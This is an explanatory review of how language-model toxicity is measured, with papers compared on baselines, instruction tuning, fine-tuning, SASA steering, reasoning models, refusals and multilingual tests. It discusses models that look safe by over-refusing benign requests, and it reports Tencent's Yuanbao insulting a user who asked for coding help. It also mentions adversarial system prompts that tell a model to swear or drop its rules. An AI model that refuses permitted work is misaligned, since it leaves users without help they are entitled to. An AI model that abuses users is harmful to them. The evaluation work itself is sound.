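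Near-ties may also help explain why small edits have such large effects. Yang and colleagues imitated DPO by changing the activations of 55 percent of each model's neurons by only 1 percent, which lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as with DPO. Sampling 25 continuations of each prompt at temperature 1 would show whether abuse had become rare or was merely the second most likely output.

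The Detoxify classifier and the probe used to steer the toxic half of each training pair were both trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so the two may treat the same words as signs of toxicity.

### The same model, different scores

Several papers publish a score for the same unmodified model on the challenge prompts:

| Model | Reported scores | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 (Lee and colleagues, using Perspective); 0.480 (Uppaal and colleagues); 0.543 (*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*); 0.545 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.092 |
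| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 (*Projecting Out the Malice*); 0.496 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.069 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 (*Projecting Out the Malice*); 0.509 (*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*) | 0.056 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.504 (*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*); 0.507 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.003 |

Yang and colleagues' scores are within 0.003 of those in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* on both models they share, so the test can be very repeatable. Most of the larger gaps between papers probably come from the length of the text scored. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* scores 20 tokens and *Projecting Out the Malice* only 10, although both cite Uppaal and colleagues for their choice. The scores for the shorter texts are lower by 0.056 and 0.069. Uppaal and colleagues' own score for GPT-2 Medium is 0.063 below the one in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, which would fit the shorter length.

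Perplexity also varies between papers. For unmodified GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia text, Lee and colleagues report 21.7 and Uppaal and colleagues report 29.7. This 8-point gap is larger than the increase in perplexity from any edit to that model that left its text readable.

Percentage reductions are somewhat more consistent between papers than the scores are. ProFS lowered GPT-J's toxicity by 17 percent in both 2026 papers, although the scores were 0.423 and 0.374. The reductions on GPT-2 Medium differed more, at 44 percent in Uppaal and colleagues' test and 55 percent in the later one.

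Within a single paper, all the methods start from the same baseline, so the margin of up to 0.04 is the better test of a difference. GLOSS's lead over ProFS clearly exceeds it on GPT-J (0.091), Qwen3-8B (0.064) and Llama (0.051). On the other three models the lead is 0.015 or less, which chance could explain. Choosing a different 500 pairs would add more variation; the standard deviation across Uppaal and colleagues' three runs of ProFS on GPT-2 Medium was 0.009. The final-layer projection also clearly leads ProFS on GPT-J (0.061), but its leads on the two Mistral models, 0.034 and 0.028, are within the margin.

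Comparisons between papers also have to allow for different baselines. GPT-J is the only model on which both 2026 methods were tested, and GLOSS scored 0.283 there and the final-layer projection 0.362. Most of that 0.079 gap could come from the baselines, which differ by 0.056. GLOSS lowered its baseline score by 38 percent and the projection lowered its own by 29 percent, so GLOSS is probably somewhat better on this model.

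## Instruction-tuned models that are clean on one prompt set and toxic on another

Instruction-tuned chat models often write so little toxic text that detoxification could barely improve their scores. But a model that looks clean in one test can look very toxic in another. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote toxic text for 1 percent of prompts in one experiment and 89 percent in another.

### What instruction tuning changed

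In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on 2,400 prompts. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts and took another 1,000 with severe toxicity scores above 0.75 from the same dataset. The remaining 400 concern race, gender, age or religion. Each model generated one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). They scored the continuations with Meta's hate-speech classifier, which also supplied the reward in the PPO course exercise, using the usual threshold of 0.5.

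For four of the models, Hawkins and colleagues could compare the pretrained version with the one that the developer had instruction-tuned. These are the shares of toxic outputs:

| Model | Random prompts, pretrained | Random prompts, instruction-tuned | Severe prompts, pretrained | Severe prompts, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 7.2% |
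| Gemma-2B | 1.3% | 0.5% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5% | 0.2% | 10.4% | 1.1% |

On random prompts, instruction tuning reduced Gemma-2-2B's toxic outputs from 15 to two. That drop is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. But even a perfect further detoxification method could remove only the remaining two, too small a change for a test of this size to detect.

On random prompts, Llama-2-7B's toxic outputs instead rose from 22 to 28. With greedy decoding, the only uncertainty comes from which 1,000 prompts were sampled. The standard error of the difference is about seven outputs, so chance could easily explain a rise of six. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would help only if all 22 prompts that drew toxic text from the pretrained model also drew it from the chat model. The six extra cases would then all point the same way, and chance would produce such a one-sided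 split about 3 percent of the time. A single exception among the 22 would raise that to 7 percent.

Whether instruction tuning seems to have helped depends on the choice of prompts. On severe prompts, toxic outputs fell from 152 with the pretrained Llama-2-7B to 78 with the chat model, a drop of more than five standard errors. On the other prompts they rose by four, so the total over all 2,400 prompts fell from 220 to 150. In a test that mixed random and severe prompts, with the same rates of toxic output as here, the chat model would have looked worse than the pretrained one if fewer than 7.5 percent of the prompts were severe.

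Hawkins and colleagues report a credible improvement for all four models, but they found it by pooling prompts, over 40 percent of which were severe. When only around 2 percent of texts are flagged, many of those flags may be classifier mistakes, which instruction tuning wouldn't remove.

### Harmless training data that brought toxicity back

Hawkins and colleagues then trained the chat models further on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions and answers that contains no intentionally toxic text. They made one pass through the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the share of toxic outputs over all 2,400 prompts. Microsoft has not released the pretrained versions of its Phi models.

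| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Gemma-2-2B was the least toxic chat model before a short training run on harmless data, which made it ten times as toxic. Llama-2-7B, the most toxic chat model, was the only one whose toxicity did not increase.

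The paper suggests that a model may either forget its safety training and drift back to its pretrained level, or pick up the patterns of the new data, in which case different models should end up at similar levels. The figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. Gemma-2B went well past its pretrained level of 5.0 percent, which forgetting alone would not produce, and Llama-2-7B stayed far below its pretrained level. The six models also ended up closer together, ranging from 0.6 to 6.3 percent before training on Dolly and from 5.8 to 8.8 percent after it. This is weak evidence, since each model was trained only once and on one dataset.

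Toxicity was just as hard to predict in chat models that other people had fine-tuned and shared. Hawkins and colleagues tested a German and a Chinese version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no credible difference in toxicity from the original across all prompts. On severe prompts, the toxicity rate was 7.2 percent for the original, 5.7 percent for the German version and 10.2 percent for the Chinese one. Based on the full scores, they judge both differences from the original credible, although the German one amounts to only 15 texts, or about 1.4 standard errors. None of the shared models came with published safety tests that could have warned users.

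### How SASA steers a model with its own representations

The experiment that found 89 percent tested SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), the method in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024). SASA adjusts token probabilities using only the vector that the language model itself computes for the text so far, without the additional models that RAD and DExperts need.

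They first ran about two million of Jigsaw's labelled comments through the model and kept the vector for the last token of each. They treated a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity label was exactly zero, which left about 1.4 million non-toxic and 0.6 million toxic comments. SASA assumes that each group's vectors form a bell-shaped cloud, with a different centre but the same shape. If μ₁ is the centre of the non-toxic group, μ₂ that of the toxic group and Σ the covariance matrix that describes the shared shape, the best boundary between the groups is flat and follows directly from

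w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2  and  b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

No training by trial and error is necessary. During generation, SASA takes each candidate token, computes the vector g for the text with that token added, and measures how far it lies from the boundary:

margin = wᵀ(g − b) / ‖w‖

A positive margin means that the text is on the non-toxic side. SASA turns the candidates' margins into shares that add up to 1 and adds them to the logits:

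new probabilities = softmax( logits + β · softmax(margins) )

Suppose the two candidates are an abusive token with a probability of 0.8 and a margin of −0.5, and a harmless one with a probability of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5. The softmax of the margins gives 0.27 and 0.73. With β = 10, the harmless token's odds increase by a factor of exp(10 × 0.46), or about 100, and its probability rises from 20 to 96 percent. With hundreds of candidates, the softmax values and the differences between them are tiny, which is probably why Ko and colleagues needed β as high as 500.

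The SASA paper proves that this rule gives the highest expected share for a given KL divergence from the model's original distribution. PPO makes the same trade-off between reward and divergence during training, while SASA makes it at every token. RAD uses the same formula but replaces the margins with a separate reward model.

On the challenge prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, SASA at β = 500 lowered the toxicity probability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.892 to 0.171 and that of the pretrained Llama-2-7B from 0.974 to 0.447. Both reductions are far larger than the effects Saglam and Kalogerias found for SASA at a temperature of 0.1.

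SASA reduced measured toxicity by 81 percent in the chat model and 54 percent in the pretrained one. Ko and colleagues suggest that it works better on the chat model because instruction tuning makes the model's vectors more informative about toxicity. Much of the difference may come from the metric. If every prompt carried equal risk, the share of single continuations that are toxic would have fallen by 91 percent for the chat model and 83 percent for the pretrained one. The two models also differ in generation and size. The comparison includes no perplexity for the chat model, so it doesn't show how much SASA affected fluency.

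### From 1 percent to 89 percent

The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also appears in the 2026 study of reasoning models, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, which used Wang and colleagues' set of challenge prompts. That makes three measurements of the same model:

| | Hawkins and colleagues | *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 random, 1,000 severe | About 1,200 challenge prompts | Challenge prompts |
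| Length of the output | Up to 50 tokens | About 150 words | Up to 20 tokens |
| Classifier | Meta's hate-speech classifier | Perspective | Perspective |
| What the figure counts | Toxic outputs, one per prompt at temperature 0 | Toxic responses | Prompts with at least one toxic text among 25 |
| Result | 1.0% random, 7.2% severe | 3.2% | 89.2% |

The prompts and the number of continuations could explain most of the difference between 1 and 89 percent. In Hawkins and colleagues' test, moving from random to severe prompts raised the figure to 7.2 percent. If each of 25 continuations had a 7.2 percent chance of being toxic, 85 percent of the prompts would produce at least one toxic text. With 25 continuations of each random prompt, the figure would be only 22 percent, so neither change would be enough alone.

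This is a rough calculation. The challenge prompts are a different selection from the severe ones, and the rate at temperature 0 may differ from the rate under random sampling. The classifiers also differ. Meta's detects abuse aimed at a group, and a score of 0.5, the threshold in all three studies, does not mean the same thing on its scale as on Perspective's. Some of these differences may raise the result and others lower it, so the close match between 85 and 89 percent may be partly luck.

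The two studies that used Perspective offer a better comparison, because their prompts were also much the same. In one, 89.2 percent of prompts produced at least one toxic text among 25 continuations. If every prompt carried equal risk, that would mean about 8.5 percent of single continuations were toxic, and uneven risk would make the share higher. The study of reasoning models found 3.2 percent. The two rates therefore differ by a factor of at least 2.7, even after allowing for the number of continuations.

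The format of the prompt may explain much of the difference. In the study of reasoning models, the system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation) described the model as a helpful assistant, and the user's message asked it to complete the text in about 150 words. A chat model can decline such a request or continue the text in a milder direction. Ko and colleagues describe their task as continuing the prompt, and their main text mentions no chat format. Without that format, a chat model may behave more like the pretrained model it came from. Running the same prompts with and without the chat format, and scoring both sets of outputs together, would measure the format's effect directly.

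### Over 30 percent toxic on prompts without slurs

A chat model can produce toxic text even when the prompt contains no open abuse. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* tested four instruction-tuned models on 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen, many of them short series of statements about one group for the model to continue. At temperature 1, between 33.7 and 39.5 percent of each model's outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest share, although in a separate test it had distinguished toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones almost perfectly.

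The study's detoxification method uses that ability. The model first writes texts and picks out the words in them that it classifies as toxic. The most frequent of these, such as "lazy", "stupid" and "hate", form a list. The model then writes new texts, and whenever a listed word appears, it is prompted to classify the text so far as toxic or not. If it classifies the text as toxic, it rewrites the passage. The original and the rewrite become a training pair for DPO.

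| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 20.0% | 1.85 | 4.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 21.5% | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.38 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 13.7% | 2.11 | 4.82 |

Perplexity more than doubled after training for two of the models. The paper describes values below 5 as good, but the low starting values may be stranger than the higher final ones. A perplexity of 1.85 means that the typical token had a probability of 54 percent, which would fit a model repeating phrases from its prompt. If so, part of the high toxicity before training was text repeated from the prompt, and part of the improvement came from teaching the models to stop repeating it.

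The choice of prompts mattered as much here as in the other experiments. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote toxic text for 33.7 percent of the ToxiGen prompts but only 9.2 percent of the prompts from ParaDetox, a collection of rude sentences paired with polite rewrites. Training on pairs made from ToxiGen cut the share of toxic outputs by 76 percent on ToxiGen but by only 20 percent on ParaDetox, where it fell to 7.3 percent.

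The study also compared its method with COUNT on ParaDetox, this time after training its method on that dataset. COUNT trains a model to prefer polite rewrites over the toxic originals. The study's method gave toxic outputs 6.4 percent of the time, and COUNT did so 6.6 percent of the time. With about 4,000 outputs each, that gap is less than half a standard error, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

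### System prompts and reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* set out to learn whether chat models become more toxic when developers turn them into reasoning models. It used three kinds of system prompt. The benign ones describe a helpful assistant, the adversarial ones tell the model to swear or to play a character without rules, and the non-toxic ones forbid offensive text. The study scored only the final answers, not the reasoning that preceded them. These are the shares of toxic responses for some of the models:

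| Model | Benign | Adversarial | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 12.6% | 54.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | 63.9% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 7.7% | 49.2% | 4.5% |
| s1.1-7B (reasoning) | 40.3% | 51.4% | 38.7% |

Under benign system prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was nine times as toxic as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although both are chat models of similar size. The label "instruction-tuned" is therefore a poor guide to how toxic a baseline still is. Adversarial system prompts hardly affected Llama but more than doubled Qwen's toxicity, so a small gap between models under one system prompt can become a large one under another.

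According to the paper's captions and summary, reasoning models are more toxic than their instruction-tuned counterparts. That is true of most of the pairs, but not of the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Both were less toxic than their instruction-tuned counterparts under every kind of system prompt.

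The study also ranks the three ways of making a reasoning model by how much toxicity they add. Here its averages mislead, because it compares each group of reasoning models with the same average over all five chat models, including some that have no counterpart in the group. Averaging only the matching chat models, from the paper's own figures for each model, changes the order. These are mean Perspective scores under benign system prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

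| How the developer added reasoning | Mean score | Rise over all five chat models | Rise over the matching chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on written-out reasoning | 41.9 | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| Distillation | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The paper describes reinforcement learning as having a milder effect than supervised training. With matching baselines, the effect of reinforcement learning is slightly larger, though each average covers only three models. For distillation, the average rise in toxicity almost disappears, but that average includes two models that became about 11 points more toxic and two that became 5 and 17 points less toxic.

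### Refusals count as clean text

A chat model can get a low toxicity score by declining to answer. *TriEval* (2026) gave four chat models, from Meta, Mistral, Google and Anthropic, a set of adversarial requests, and all four refused every one. The refusals from Llama 3 and Mistral both scored 0.05 on a request for a message telling someone that they are worthless. Such a test shows that the models refuse open requests for abuse, but it can't rank them or show an improvement from a detoxification method.

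Refusals probably also explain why adversarial system prompts had so little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its mean score stayed at 8.1 when the system prompt told it to swear, which would have been unlikely if the model had often complied. The study reports refusal rates for some of its other tests but not for toxicity.

Refusing abusive requests is often the right response, but counting refusals as clean text can hide how toxic a model's answers are. Suppose model A answers all 100 prompts in a test and writes ten toxic texts, while model B refuses 80 and writes four toxic texts for the other 20. Across all prompts, B's toxic share is 4 percent and A's is 10 percent, but among the prompts each model answered, B's share is 20 percent and A's is still 10. B would also be of little use to a moderator who needed a summary of an abusive thread. Reporting both the refusal rate and the toxic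 share among answers would show how much of a low score comes from refusals.

Some low scores do not depend on refusals. Hawkins and colleagues tested a shared version of Gemma-2-2B whose developer had tried to remove its tendency to refuse. They found that 0.8 percent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 0.6 percent for the original. If the removal worked, the original's low score came mostly from how it continued the prompts. By contrast, 10.0 percent of outputs from an "uncensored" version of Llama-2-7B were toxic, compared with 6.3 percent for the original.

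### Prompts in other languages

Nearly all of these tests are in English. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages and tested more than 60 models. Toxicity was higher in languages with fewer resources, such as training text, and in larger models. A chat model that looks clean in English may therefore be more toxic in other languages.

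A smaller experiment in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite pattern. The multilingual model Aya Expanse was given toxic sentences to complete in nine languages. Its average Perspective score was highest in English, at 30.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and lowest in Amharic, at 15.5. Amharic has far less text online than English, so the score may be low because Perspective misses abuse in Amharic rather than because the model writes less of it. The researchers used only Perspective because they had no robust alternative that covered all the languages.

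They then trained the model on 300 harmless sentences in one language and tested it in all nine. Training on Spanish or German lowered the average score by 9 to 10 points. Training on English lowered the English score by 1.8 points but raised the Chinese score by 12.9, which an English-only test would have missed. Four of the nine training languages raised the average, so, as with Dolly, clean training data did not guarantee a cleaner model. Training on harmless Chinese sentences made even the Chinese output more toxic.

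### What developers report in 2026

Developers used to publish results on tests like these. Hawkins and colleagues note that the technical reports for Llama 2, Gemma and Phi-3 included toxicity rates. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* covers more recent reports, including those for Qwen3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and lists none with a toxicity evaluation, although most covered safety in other ways.

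OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. They measure the safe completion rate, the share of conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI introduced these benchmarks because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on the older ones. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the failure rates do not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor overall. Its score for hateful content was lower on requests that combined images and text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

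The hate scores are close to perfect even on the harder sets. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI published six of them, and all were 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965. A test of 57 conversations would give these scores with zero, one or two failures, and the extremism scores fit a test of 53. If the hate test is that small, a model that fails on about 5 percent of such conversations could still get a perfect score.

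For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category and compared models with an exact paired McNemar test. This test uses only the conversations on which two models got different verdicts, and checks whether those verdicts favor one model more than chance would explain. Reaching the usual threshold for significance takes at least six such conversations, all favoring the same model. On 57 conversations, a model's score could therefore fall from 1.000 to 0.912 without a significant change, so finding no significant difference in a category this small is weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

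Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests that its models answer harmlessly. For Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, the share was 98.76 percent (±0.29) across a wide range of topics in its usage policy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 also describes how often the model refuses benign requests, because a model can look safe by refusing too much. Anthropic has added harder versions of both the harmful and the benign requests. OpenAI also checks how often GPT-6 Astra refuses benign requests.

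These measures suit chatbots better than prompts made of half-sentences from the web, and they score responses against a policy rather than by their wording. But a rate that covers weapons, fraud and self-harm along with hate can't be converted into a toxicity probability. A test built from harmful requests would also probably miss failures like that of Tencent's Yuanbao, which insulted a user who had only asked for help with code. Finding such failures would require scoring a very large sample of ordinary conversations.
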